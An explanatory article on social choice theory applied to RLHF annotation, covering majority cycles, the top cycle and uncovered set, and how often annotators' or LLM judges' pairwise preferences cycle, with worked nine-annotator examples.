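# Aggregating annotators' pairwise preferences when majority cycles leave no Condorcet winner

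## What is a majority cycle, and why does it leave no clear winner?

A majority cycle occurs when most members of a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and yet most prefer C to A. No option beats all the others, so majority rule gives no clear winner. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785. It is one of the founding problems of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

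Developers of AI language models now face this problem too. They hire annotators to read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, then train the model toward the preferred responses. Annotators often disagree, so somebody has to decide what the group prefers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers already make such decisions implicitly, and often badly, and that voting theory can help them avoid some naive mistakes.

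### From labels to a majority relation

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators compare or rank responses. Second, developers merge the labels when several annotators have judged the same responses. Third, they fit a reward model to the resulting labels. Fourth, they use the reward model to fine-tune the language model.

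A reward model gives each response a single score that estimates how much annotators would like it. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments because a language model in training writes far more responses than people could read. The scores rank all responses from best to worst, which suggests they will have trouble representing preferences that form a cycle.

The circle appears at the merging step, which begins with counting. For two responses x and y, the margin of x over y is

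margin(x, y) = (number of annotators who prefer x to y) − (number who prefer y to x).

If the margin is positive, x beats y. The majority relation is the full record of which response beats which. When the number of annotators is odd and nobody declares a tie, every pair has a winner. Drawing an arrow from each pair's winner to its loser turns the majority relation into a graph that voting theorists call a tournament, by analogy with a league in which every team plays every other team once.

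A table of margins holds more information than a tournament, in which a 9–0 result and a 5–4 result give the same arrow. Developers often keep only the arrow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe majority vote as the standard way to merge several annotators' labels in *Diverging Preferences*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems discard the split behind the vote as noise. A cycle can appear only where people have compared at least three responses to the same prompt.

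### Nine annotators, four responses

Suppose nine annotators each rank four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Four annotators rank them A, B, D, C; three rank them B, D, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B, D. Each cell in the table below shows how many annotators prefer the row's response to the column's, with the margin in brackets.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6–3 (+3) | 4–5 (−1) | 6–3 (+3) |
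| B | 3–6 (−3) | – | 7–2 (+5) | 9–0 (+9) |
| C | 5–4 (+1) | 2–7 (−5) | – | 2–7 (−5) |
| D | 3–6 (−3) | 0–9 (−9) | 7–2 (+5) | – |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There is also a longer cycle, from A to B to D to C and back to A.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. There is none here because A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to both B and D, and D loses to both A and B. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers a different one. Five annotators prefer C to A, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer A to B.

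Each of the nine annotators gave a consistent ranking. The contradiction arises because a different set of annotators forms each majority. The group of four and the pair put A over B, the four and the three put B over C, and the three and the pair put C over A. Every annotator belongs to two of these majorities, but none belongs to all three, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C to be consistent.

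A consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a three-way cycle, so nine annotators can supply at most 18 agreements. A cycle needs only 15, five for each arrow, and the example uses all 18 (six, seven and five). For consistent annotators who all judge all three pairs, the three winning shares can therefore never add up to more than 200%, and the weakest arrow never exceeds two thirds of the vote. A cycle with 80% majorities on all three arrows cannot come from such annotators.

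David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with consistent individual rankings can produce any pattern of majority preferences, including longer cycles. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives the construction, which adds two voters for each pair where a majority should prefer x to y. One ranks x first, y second, and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters cancel out on every pair except x and y, where they add two votes for x. With m responses, this takes at most m(m − 1) voters, and later work needed far fewer. The proof shows that cycles can occur even when every annotator is careful and consistent, but because its voters are artificial, it doesn't show how common cycles are among real annotators.

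### The top cycle, and why it is too generous

When no single response wins, we can name a group of winners instead. A set of responses is dominant if every member beats every response outside the set. At least one dominant set always exists, because the set of all responses has nothing outside it to beat. Of any two dominant sets, one must contain the other. Otherwise each would have a response that the other lacks, and those two responses would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So there is always a smallest dominant set, called the top cycle or the Smith set. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) lists several other names for it, which suggests that people have reinvented it often.

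When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle contains only that response. Otherwise, it contains the responses that form cycles at the top and excludes any response that loses to all of them. If the nine annotators had also seen a fifth response that lost to A, B, C and D, the top cycle would exclude it.

Among the four responses, the smallest dominant set excludes none. A dominant set that contains A must also contain C, because C beats A. It must then contain B and D, because both beat C, so it includes all four responses. Starting from any other response gives the same result.

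That is awkward because all nine annotators rank D below B, so D is Pareto-dominated. D stays in the top cycle because the definition also counts indirect wins. A response belongs to the top cycle exactly when a chain of arrows leads from it to every other response, and D qualifies because it beats C, C beats A, and A beats B. This three-step chain from D to B counts as much as B's unanimous win over D. Brandt and colleagues use the same tournament, with different letters, as a textbook example in which the top cycle selects all four options.

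Brandt and Lederer regard this as the main drawback of the top cycle but think it tolerable. They argue that unanimous preferences become rare as the number of voters grows, and that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only rule using margins alone under which no voter can gain by misreporting a preference, given a particular definition of a gain when the outcome is a set. The argument about unanimity looks weaker for AI training than for elections, because the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined have between three and five annotators per pair, and unanimity is not unusual in a panel of four.

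Deleting responses like D before computing the top cycle still leaves the developer with A, B and C and no way to choose among them. Voting theorists have looked for finer rules, such as the uncovered set, which removes D without a separate step. But no refinement will satisfy everybody. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method that turns every possible collection of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking must sometimes override a unanimous preference, let the group's ranking of a pair depend on how people rank other options, or always copy the ranking of one fixed person.

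Majority voting on pairs does not guarantee a consistent group ranking. Most other rules drop the requirement to judge each pair in isolation, but in different ways, and the differences matter most when there is a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, where three rules produce different winners from the same ballots. A beats B by 12–11, B beats C by 13–10, and C beats A by 15–8. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority result, elects B.

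### Too few labels, or people who want different things

A majority cycle can depend on a single label, so its source is worth checking before choosing a rule. In the nine-annotator example, the narrowest majority prefers C to A, 5–4. If one of those five annotators had preferred A, then A would beat C 5–4 and, since it already beats B and D, would be the Condorcet winner.

Suppose the nine annotators are a random sample from a large population in which 55% prefer A to C. By the binomial distribution, a panel of nine will still show a majority for C about 38% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 16% of the time. If A also beats B and D in that population, A is the Condorcet winner, and sampling noise has hidden this in the small panel's votes. Collecting more labels on the close pair, A and C, would fix this.

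Individual annotators are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 68.0% of cases, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, and because the scale had a middle option, a mismatch was not necessarily a full reversal. Still, if slight preferences are this unstable, a 5–4 result on a close pair deserves little confidence. Some labels may reflect no preference at all, because annotators have to choose something even when they have no view; *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes this possibility in its account of annotation.

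The same nine rankings can also come from value disagreement, if "value" includes taste in prose. Suppose the prompt asks what Schrödinger's cat is. A is a short, plain answer, B is a long one for general readers, C is a technical account, and D is B with a clumsy layout. Four annotators want a short answer with no equations. Three want as much explanation as they can get. Two know some physics and want C or, failing that, something short. All nine rankings make sense, and none is a mistake. If the public divides in the same proportions, a panel of nine thousand will show the same cycle, with C ahead of A by roughly 5,000 to 4,000, so collecting more labels will only make the cycle more certain.

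There is decent evidence that much of the disagreement in real preference data is of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two datasets and found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these cases by cause. Differing preferences about response length contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the researchers sorted the cases by hand and three of them agreed only moderately when they coded the same 100 examples. Disagreement on one pair also does not establish a cycle, which requires conflicting majorities across at least three pairs.

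Halpern and colleagues observe that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single truth. Coyne argues that whether this is legitimate depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to apply the developer's own standards to new cases, a dissenting label can count as statistical noise. If they are reporting what a community finds acceptable, the split is what the developer wants to measure, and reducing it to a yes or no loses information. If they are deciding on the public's behalf, how to settle their conflicts is a question of fairness that statistics alone cannot answer.

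One cannot tell from a 5–4 tally which situation one is in. Asking the same people again shows how stable their answers are, and asking new people shows whether the margin persists. In the nine-annotator example, the obvious comparison to collect more judgments on is A against C, because reversing that result would give the group a Condorcet winner.

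## How often do annotators' judgments form cycles?

How often majority preferences form cycles depends on how much the annotators' rankings differ. If everyone ranks the responses the same way, there are no cycles. The usual theoretical benchmark, which voting theorists call impartial culture, is at the other extreme. It assumes that each person picks a ranking independently and at random, with every ranking equally likely.

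### Random rankings

Three responses, A, B and C, can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The majority preference forms a cycle in 12 of them. In six of these, each annotator holds a different one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. In the other six, each holds a different one of the reversed rankings, CBA, ACB and BAC. If all 216 combinations are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

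Larger panels cycle more often. The covariances that Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate imply that in a very large panel the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A behave like three normal random variables, each pair with a correlation of −1/3. The majority cycles when all three margins have the same sign, which happens with probability

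1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

More responses also make it harder for one of them to beat all the others. The table shows the probability that there is no Condorcet winner when all rankings are equally likely.

| Responses | Three annotators | Very many annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 48.9% |

With four or more responses, a cycle can also occur among the responses that a Condorcet winner beats, so the chance of finding any cycle is higher than these figures.

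### Why a large enough set almost always contains a cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three annotators each rank all the responses without ties, and that the annotators draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model. This model gives each response a positive weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. Equal weights give impartial culture. Unequal weights make some responses more popular, but the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest must stay above some fixed positive number however many responses there are.

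The proof first shows that, without ties, every cycle contains a three-way cycle. If the shortest cycle among its members had more than three responses, it would start with A beating B and end with some response Z beating A. Z could not also beat B, because leaving out A would then give a shorter cycle. So B would beat Z, and A, B and Z would form a three-way cycle, which is also shorter.

The next step divides the responses into separate triples: the first three, the next three, and so on. Because no response belongs to two triples, each triple gives an independent chance of a cycle. With three annotators and equal weights that chance is 1/18, so for n responses

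P(cycle) ≥ 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋,

where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. For unequal weights and m annotators, the proof uses a cruder estimate. Any particular ranking of a triple has probability at least r²/6, and at least one way of assigning rankings to the annotators produces a cycle. Therefore

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − (1 − (r²/6)^m)^⌊n/3⌋.

This second formula holds for three annotators and for five or more. Four annotators are a special case because a strict majority of four is three votes. A three-way cycle would need nine votes that agree with its arrows, and four consistent annotators can supply only eight. The proof therefore uses groups of four responses when there are four annotators.

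Neither formula guarantees much for the handful of responses that annotators usually compare. With three annotators and equal weights, the first gives 5.6% for four responses and 15.8% for ten, and reaches 50% at 39. In the same setting, the second reaches 50% only at 450 responses, because it counts one of the 12 combinations that produce a cycle. That number rises to 28,746 if the largest weight is twice the smallest, and to 16,170 with equal weights and five annotators.

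These are weaknesses of the estimate, and the true probabilities are higher. The proof uses only three of the 120 triples that ten responses contain. The table above gives a 32.4% chance that three annotators with random rankings leave ten responses without a Condorcet winner, about twice the first formula's lower bound for a cycle of any kind.

The same paper shows that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows, though slowly when there are few annotators. With three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for random rankings. If the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, it becomes almost certain that every response has a rival that all the annotators,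 or all but one, prefer to it.

### What the theorem leaves open

It is debatable how much these limits matter for AI training. Lin and colleagues list RLHF among the applications with few voters and many options, and a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, but annotators see only a few of them. In a huge set, the guaranteed cycle may involve three near-identical paraphrases or three poor answers that nobody would choose. The condition on the weights is also hard to believe for such a set, because most of the texts a model could produce would be hardly any annotator's first choice.

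There is a more basic reason for caution. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn annotator prefers x to y with probability

weight(x) / (weight(x) + weight(y)),

which is above one half exactly when x has the larger weight. The population's majority preferences therefore follow the order of the weights and cannot cycle. Cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample. For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and the probability falls towards zero as the panel grows. With equal weights, every pair is exactly tied in the population, and even a huge panel's narrow majorities are accidents of sampling.

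So the theorem is a good reason to expect cycles in small panels that judge many responses. It doesn't show that people's values conflict, as they did in the Schrödinger's cat example, in a way that would produce cycles in the whole public's preferences.

### Elections and benchmarks

In a 2014 review of published studies, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 real elections, or 9.4%. The rate for elections in general is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write up an election that has a cycle.

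Real preferences may cycle less than random ones partly because they tend to share some structure. Suppose annotators differ only in how long they like a response to be. Each has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and with an odd number of annotators they never produce a majority cycle.

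Preferences over three responses are single-peaked if at least one of the three is nobody's last choice. Among A, B and C, four of the nine annotators in the earlier example rank C last, three rank A last and two rank B last. Their preferences are therefore not single-peaked, so length alone could not have caused the disagreement.

Evaluation of AI systems offers a larger set of examples, although the voters are not people. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics as voters and language models as options, using results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter outputs. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, which in turn was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter outputs. Each model therefore beat the next on two of the three metrics, which produced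 a majority cycle.

They searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The rate is high partly because a subject counts if even one triple of models cycles, and 23 models form 1,771 triples. If three metrics ranked the models at random, about 98 of those triples would cycle on average. Accuracy and speed also often conflict. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when conflicting criteria rank many options, but it is weak evidence of how often people's judgments of four responses would cycle.

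The same study found plenty of structure too. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject.

### Inconsistent judges

An inconsistent annotator, unlike the nine in the earlier example, either prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or answers the same question differently when asked again. Such inconsistency doesn't necessarily create a majority cycle. If annotators share an underlying ranking and make independent mistakes, a large enough panel will usually recover that ranking.

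Careless labels can produce many majority cycles. If an odd number of annotators each flip a coin for every pair among three items, the three majority results are also coin flips. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so the majority preferences form a cycle 25% of the time. That is almost three times the rate for a large panel whose members each hold a random but consistent ranking.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues measured inconsistency in two datasets with 100-point scales. People rate language model responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers paired closely similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

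Both percentages should be read with caution. The PRISM figures don't fit together well. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce the paper's mean gap of 23.7 points. The individual cases are easier to interpret. In 44 of them, the same person gave an identical response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

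The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. For four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap between the scores may be reasonable. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a fairer test. In 29% of the 281 observations for those pairs, the scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30.

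This is good evidence that people's ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show how often majorities cycle. Majorities based on several people's scores can form a cycle, but one person's scores from a single sitting cannot, because scoring every response ranks them all, possibly with ties.

Language models used as judges can also produce cyclic judgments. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had several models make pairwise comparisons of ten responses to each problem. With GPT-4o as the judge, the comparisons contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH.

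GPT-4o was not simply guessing, since flipping a coin for every pair would have given it about a one in ten million chance of avoiding a cycle among ten responses. But ten responses contain 120 triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough for a problem to count as cyclic, so the percentages make the judge look less consistent than it was on a typical triple. Some of the responses may also have been about equally good. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better. These cycles reflect one judge's inconsistency, which Hu and colleagues treat as noise around a true ranking and try to remove, an approach that comes up again under training methods.

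### Why most preference data cannot settle the question

A direct count of majority cycles among people who compare AI responses would be more useful than any of these substitutes, but no one seems to have published one for MultiPref or PRISM. Zhang and colleagues' disagreement figures for MultiPref cover only single pairs.

Most preference datasets cannot be used to count majority cycles. Many have only two responses per prompt, which is too few to form a cycle. Others have three or more responses but only one label per pair. Three labels from three different people may well form a cycle, but each label records one person's opinion rather than a majority's.

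Suppose 70% of the public prefers A to B, 70% prefers B to C, and 70% prefers A to C. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, but if a different random person labels each pair, the three labels will form one 21% of the time. Now suppose the majority preferences do form a cycle, with 60% on the majority side for each pair. Labels collected the same way will form a cycle 28% of the time. These rates are so close that one set of three labels is almost no help in telling the two populations apart. Having one consistent person label all three pairs is no better, because those labels will never form a cycle, whatever the public thinks.

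Collecting several labels per pair helps, but it also matters whether the same people judge every pair. MultiPref has four labels per pair. If the same four people judge all three pairs, each consistently and without ties, a strict three-way majority cycle is impossible, for the reason that made four annotators a special case in the proof, though some pairs may end in a 2–2 vote. If different people judge each pair, a cycle may come from the change of annotators. With three consistent annotators who judge all three pairs, every three-way cycle consists of three 2–1 votes, and changing any one of the majority labels breaks it.

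A convincing count of cycles would need at least three responses to each prompt and an odd number of annotators who each judge every pair. The annotators should also judge some pairs twice, to help distinguish cycles that come from stable preferences from those that come from careless answers.

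## Which responses does the uncovered set keep?

In the nine-annotator example, the top cycle keeps D even though every annotator ranks D below B. The uncovered set is a stricter rule that removes D. Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980) proposed it independently, building on an idea Donald Gillies used in game theory in 1959.

### Covering

Response x covers response y when x beats y and every response that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the responses that no other response covers.

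To find it in the example, take each of the six majority results and check whether the winner covers the loser.

| Result | What the loser beats | Does the winner beat that too? |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C and D | No, A loses to C |
| A beats D | C | No, A loses to C |
| B beats C | A | No, B loses to A |
| B beats D | C | Yes |
| C beats A | B and D | No, C loses to both |
| D beats C | A | No, D loses to A |

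The only case of covering is B over D, so the uncovered set is A, B and C. In the Schrödinger's cat version, the rule drops the clumsily laid-out answer and keeps the short, long and technical ones.

C loses 7–2 to both B and D, but it stays in the uncovered set because it beats A, which neither B nor D does.

### The two-step test

Equivalently, if no pair is tied, a response is uncovered exactly when, for every other response, it either beats that response or beats a third response that does.

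To see why, suppose that x beats y. If x does not cover y, then y beats some response z that x does not beat. With no ties, z must beat x, so y reaches x in two steps through z. Conversely, if y beats some z that beats x, then x does not beat everything that y beats, so x does not cover y. Applying this to every x that beats y proves that the test is correct.

In the example, A beats B and D and reaches C through B. B beats C and D and reaches A through C. C beats A and reaches B and D through A. D beats C and reaches A through C, but it needs a third step to reach B, so the uncovered set excludes it.

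Graph theorists call a response that passes the test a king. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (2021) treats the uncovered set and the top cycle as members of one family that differ only in how many steps they allow. With four responses, allowing a third step includes D again.

The test also gives a simple algorithm. Write the majority relation as a matrix M, with a 1 where the row's response beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of M² counts the two-step routes from one response to another. Adding M for the direct wins and the identity matrix I for the diagonal gives

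| M² + M + I | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The uncovered responses are those whose rows contain no zero. D's row has one in column B.

Computing the uncovered set of m responses by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about m³ steps, or a million for a hundred responses. Brandt and colleagues put the fastest method at the order of m^2.38. Either is little work compared with labeling, because a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs and several people have to judge each one. Finding a single uncovered response, or king, takes fewer comparisons, on the order of m^1.5, according to a 2003 result that Ismaili Alaoui and Mande (2025) cite in *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings*. But *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) points out that finding one king is a different task from listing all of them.

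### What the rule guarantees

Several of the rule's advantages have short proofs, which assume that there are no ties.

**The uncovered set always keeps the responses with the most wins.** If x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x has at least one more win than y. A response with the most wins (the highest Copeland score) therefore cannot be covered. Some response always has the highest score, so the uncovered set is never empty.

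**The uncovered set contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one.** A response that beats all the others also beats everything they beat, so it covers all of them.

**The uncovered set lies inside the top cycle.** Every member of the top cycle beats every response outside it, so an outside response can beat only other outside responses. Every member of the top cycle therefore covers every outside response.

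The uncovered set excludes a response y if all annotators rank some other response x above it. Anyone who ranks y above a third response z also ranks x above z, so x beats y and every response that y beats.

This last proof holds only if the same consistent annotators judge every pair. If a different panel judges each pair, a unanimous vote for B over D is no evidence of how the people comparing B with C will vote.

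Brandt and colleagues also report a converse, which Brandt and Geist proved in 2014. Any rule that uses only which responses beat which, and never selects a response that everyone ranks below another, must choose from the uncovered set. This is because whenever x covers y, annotators who all rank x above y could have produced the same majority results.

McGarvey's construction, described earlier, can produce annotators who all rank x above y. When x covers y, any third response z must beat both, lose to both, or lose to x and beat y. The artificial voters can therefore put x above y in every ranking, either directly or with z between them. A rule that uses only the arrows cannot distinguish this case from others with the same arrows, so it has to exclude y to avoid ever keeping a response that everyone ranks below another. The drawback is that the uncovered set would remove D even if B had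 beaten it by a single vote, as long as the arrows were the same.

The uncovered set also handles near-copies well. B and D both lose to A and beat C, so they form what voting theorists call a component. The uncovered set is composition-consistent, which here means that it treats B and D as one entry in a cycle with A and C, then keeps the better of the two. Adding more versions of B that also lose to A and beat C would not remove A or C. If responses were chosen by number of wins, adding D would eliminate C. A, B and C have one win each without D, but A and B each gain a second win by beating D.

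Hervé Moulin showed in 1986 that the uncovered set is the smallest rule that treats all responses alike, selects only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and satisfies a condition called expansion. Expansion requires that a response selected from each of two sets also be selected from their union.

The proof uses the two-step test. Let x be an uncovered response and y any other. If x beats y, a rule that meets the conditions must select x from that pair. If y beats x, then x beats some z that beats y, so the three form a cycle. A rule that treats responses alike must select all three, including x. These pairs and triples contain every response, so by expansion the rule must select x from the full set. The uncovered set itself satisfies expansion, because a response that reaches everything within two steps in each of two sets also does so in their union.

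The strength of this argument depends on how attractive expansion is. Expansion seems reasonable for a developer who compares responses in overlapping batches and wants a response that survives every batch to survive when the batches are combined. But it is a reason to keep responses, so a developer who wants a short list may prefer to give it up.

### Ties produce several versions

With an even number of annotators, some pairs of responses may be tied. Definitions of covering that are equivalent without ties can then give different results. In *Uncovered Sets*, Duggan (2011) compares three established definitions, named after Gillies, Georges Bordes and Richard McKelvey, and adds two of his own, deep and shallow covering.

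Suppose four annotators rank the responses W, X, Y and Z in the orders WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and WZXY. W beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats Z, each by 3–1. The other three pairs are tied 2–2. For these rankings, the five versions of the uncovered set keep four different sets of responses.

| Version | x covers y when | Uncovered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | x beats y and everything that y beats or ties | W, X, Y, Z |
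| McKelvey | the Gillies and Bordes conditions both hold | W, X, Y, Z |
| Gillies | x beats y, and everything that beats x also beats y | W, Y, Z |
| Bordes | x beats y and everything that y beats | W, X, Y |
| Shallow | x beats or ties y and everything that y beats | None |

Under Gillies's definition, W covers X because nothing beats W. Under Bordes's definition, W does not cover X, because X beats Y and W only ties with Y. Instead, Y covers Z, because Z beats nothing.

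The versions differ in which steps of their two-step tests may be ties. Shallow covering allows no ties. Gillies's version allows a tie in the first step, Bordes's in the second, McKelvey's in either but not both, and the deep version in both. In all but the shallow version, a direct tie is also enough.

The deep uncovered set is always the largest, followed by McKelvey's, which contains both the Gillies and Bordes sets. The shallow set lies inside all of them. Neither the Gillies set nor the Bordes set has to contain the other, and Duggan gives a six-option example in which they share no members.

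McKelvey's version seems the best default. Like the Gillies and Bordes versions, it always keeps at least one response from a finite set, whereas the shallow version may keep none. It excludes any response that everyone ranks below another response, which the deep version may not. For example, if one annotator ranks three responses W, X, Y and another ranks them Y, W, X, both put W above X, but the deep version keeps X because Y ties with both W and X. McKelvey's set always contains the minimal covering set, a finer rule defined below, while the Gillies and Bordes sets may leave out some of its members.

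A developer can avoid the choice by using an odd number of annotators and asking them not to declare ties, at the risk of collecting some arbitrary answers.

### Counting votes as well as wins

Ordinary covering depends only on which response wins each majority comparison, whereas the weighted uncovered set also uses the vote counts. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026), x covers y in the weighted sense when x beats or ties y and wins at least as many votes as y against every third response, with at least one of these comparisons strict.

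In the nine-annotator example, B only just meets this standard against D. B beats D 9–0, but both receive three votes against A and seven against C. So the weighted uncovered set is also A, B and C.

Now suppose that one of the three annotators who ranked the responses B, D, C, A changes to D, C, B, A. No arrow changes direction, so B still covers D in the ordinary sense. But B no longer covers D in the weighted sense, because B now receives six votes against C while D still receives seven. D joins the weighted uncovered set even though eight of the nine annotators prefer B to D.

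With an odd number of annotators and no ties, weighted covering implies ordinary covering, so the weighted uncovered set is never smaller than the ordinary one. Using margins makes exclusion harder because a response can avoid being covered by another by getting just one more vote than that response against a third. The weighted rule still excludes D when every annotator ranks it below B, by the same proof as before.

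The ordinary rule is also easier to explain to someone whose preferred response has lost. Contet and colleagues calculate how much of the tally is needed to prove that a response loses whatever the rest contains. For the ordinary uncovered set with m responses, m − 1 majority results are enough. With four responses, three results can exclude D: B beats D, B beats C, and A beats D. The last two rule out both two-step routes from D to B. For the weighted version, their formula gives 23 individual votes in an example of this size.

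### How much does it leave in?

A common objection is that the uncovered set hardly narrows the choice. With four responses and no ties, it keeps one response if there is a Condorcet winner and three otherwise. The six pairwise majorities can turn out in 64 ways, of which 32 produce a Condorcet winner. In another eight, three responses form a cycle and each beats the fourth. The remaining 24 have the same structure as the nine-annotator example.

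In large random tournaments, it usually removes nothing. Suppose a coin flip decides every pair among m responses. For x to cover y, x must beat y, and no third response may provide a two-step route from y to x. Each third response provides one with probability 1/4. Adding up the chances for every possible pair gives

P(some response is covered) ≤ [m(m − 1)/2] · (3/4)^(m−2).

This bound is about 14% for 30 responses and 1.4% for 40. It falls because each extra response adds another possible two-step route between any two others, until almost every response can reach every other in two steps.

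Coin flips are a poor model of responses that differ in quality. In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2018) let each pair of responses have its own odds, as long as the less likely winner has at least some probability p. They prove that the uncovered set still keeps every response with probability approaching one as the number of responses, m, grows. This holds even if p falls as m grows, provided it falls more slowly than √(log m / m). For a fixed p of 10%, the argument used for coin flips guarantees a less than 1% chance of excluding any response only when there are about 2,000 responses, far more than annotators usually see.

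Their theorem also assumes that the results of different pairs are independent, which isn't true of consistent annotators, because their rankings link the results. Saile and Suksompong report that Brandt and Seedig ran experiments with more realistic models of preferences and found most such rules much more selective than the random results suggest. The objection is more serious for careless labels, which are closer to independent coin flips.

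In *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, Epstein (1997) raises a problem that doesn't depend on randomness. When people divide a benefit and each cares only about their own share, the uncovered set includes nearly every division in the Pareto set, which contains the divisions where no one can get more without someone else getting less.

An example with three people shows why. Suppose x divides 100 units among them as 60, 30 and 10, y as 65, 35 and 0, and z as 0, 95 and 5. The first two people prefer y to x, so y beats x. But the first and third prefer x to z, and the second and third prefer z to y. So x reaches y in two steps, and y does not cover x. When shares can be divided freely, it is usually possible to form a new majority by offering one member of the old one a larger share.

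Epstein concludes that the result casts doubt on the uncovered set as a general solution, and that predicting who gets what requires a model of the institutions that structure the decision. Annotators might face a similar conflict if each wanted a different topic to fill an answer of fixed length. In that case, the uncovered set may remove little more than the responses nobody should want. The discussion of the heart returns to spatial versions of the rule, which apply when options form a continuous range.

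### When a rejected response changes the result

Another problem is that applying the rule to its own output can shrink the set again. Brandt and colleagues give a five-option example that extends the tournament used here. It keeps the six arrows between A, B, C and D, and adds a response E that beats B but loses to A, C and D.

A covers E because A beats both E and B, the only response E beats. But B no longer covers D, because D beats E and B does not. The uncovered set is now A, B, C and D. Applying the rule again to these four leaves A, B and C, because B covers D once E is gone.

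The original nine annotators could not have produced this result. They all rank B above D, so if a majority of them preferred D to E, at least as many would prefer B to E. McGarvey's theorem implies that some other panel could produce it.

This is awkward for a developer, because D's place in the set depends on whether the batch happens to include a poor response. Repeating the rule until nothing more drops out solves this problem, but Brandt and colleagues warn that repeated rules of this kind often violate monotonicity. Under a monotonic rule, a selected response stays selected if one of its defeats becomes a win.

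### Finer rules and what they cost

Voting theorists have proposed several smaller sets, all of which lie inside the uncovered set when there are no ties.

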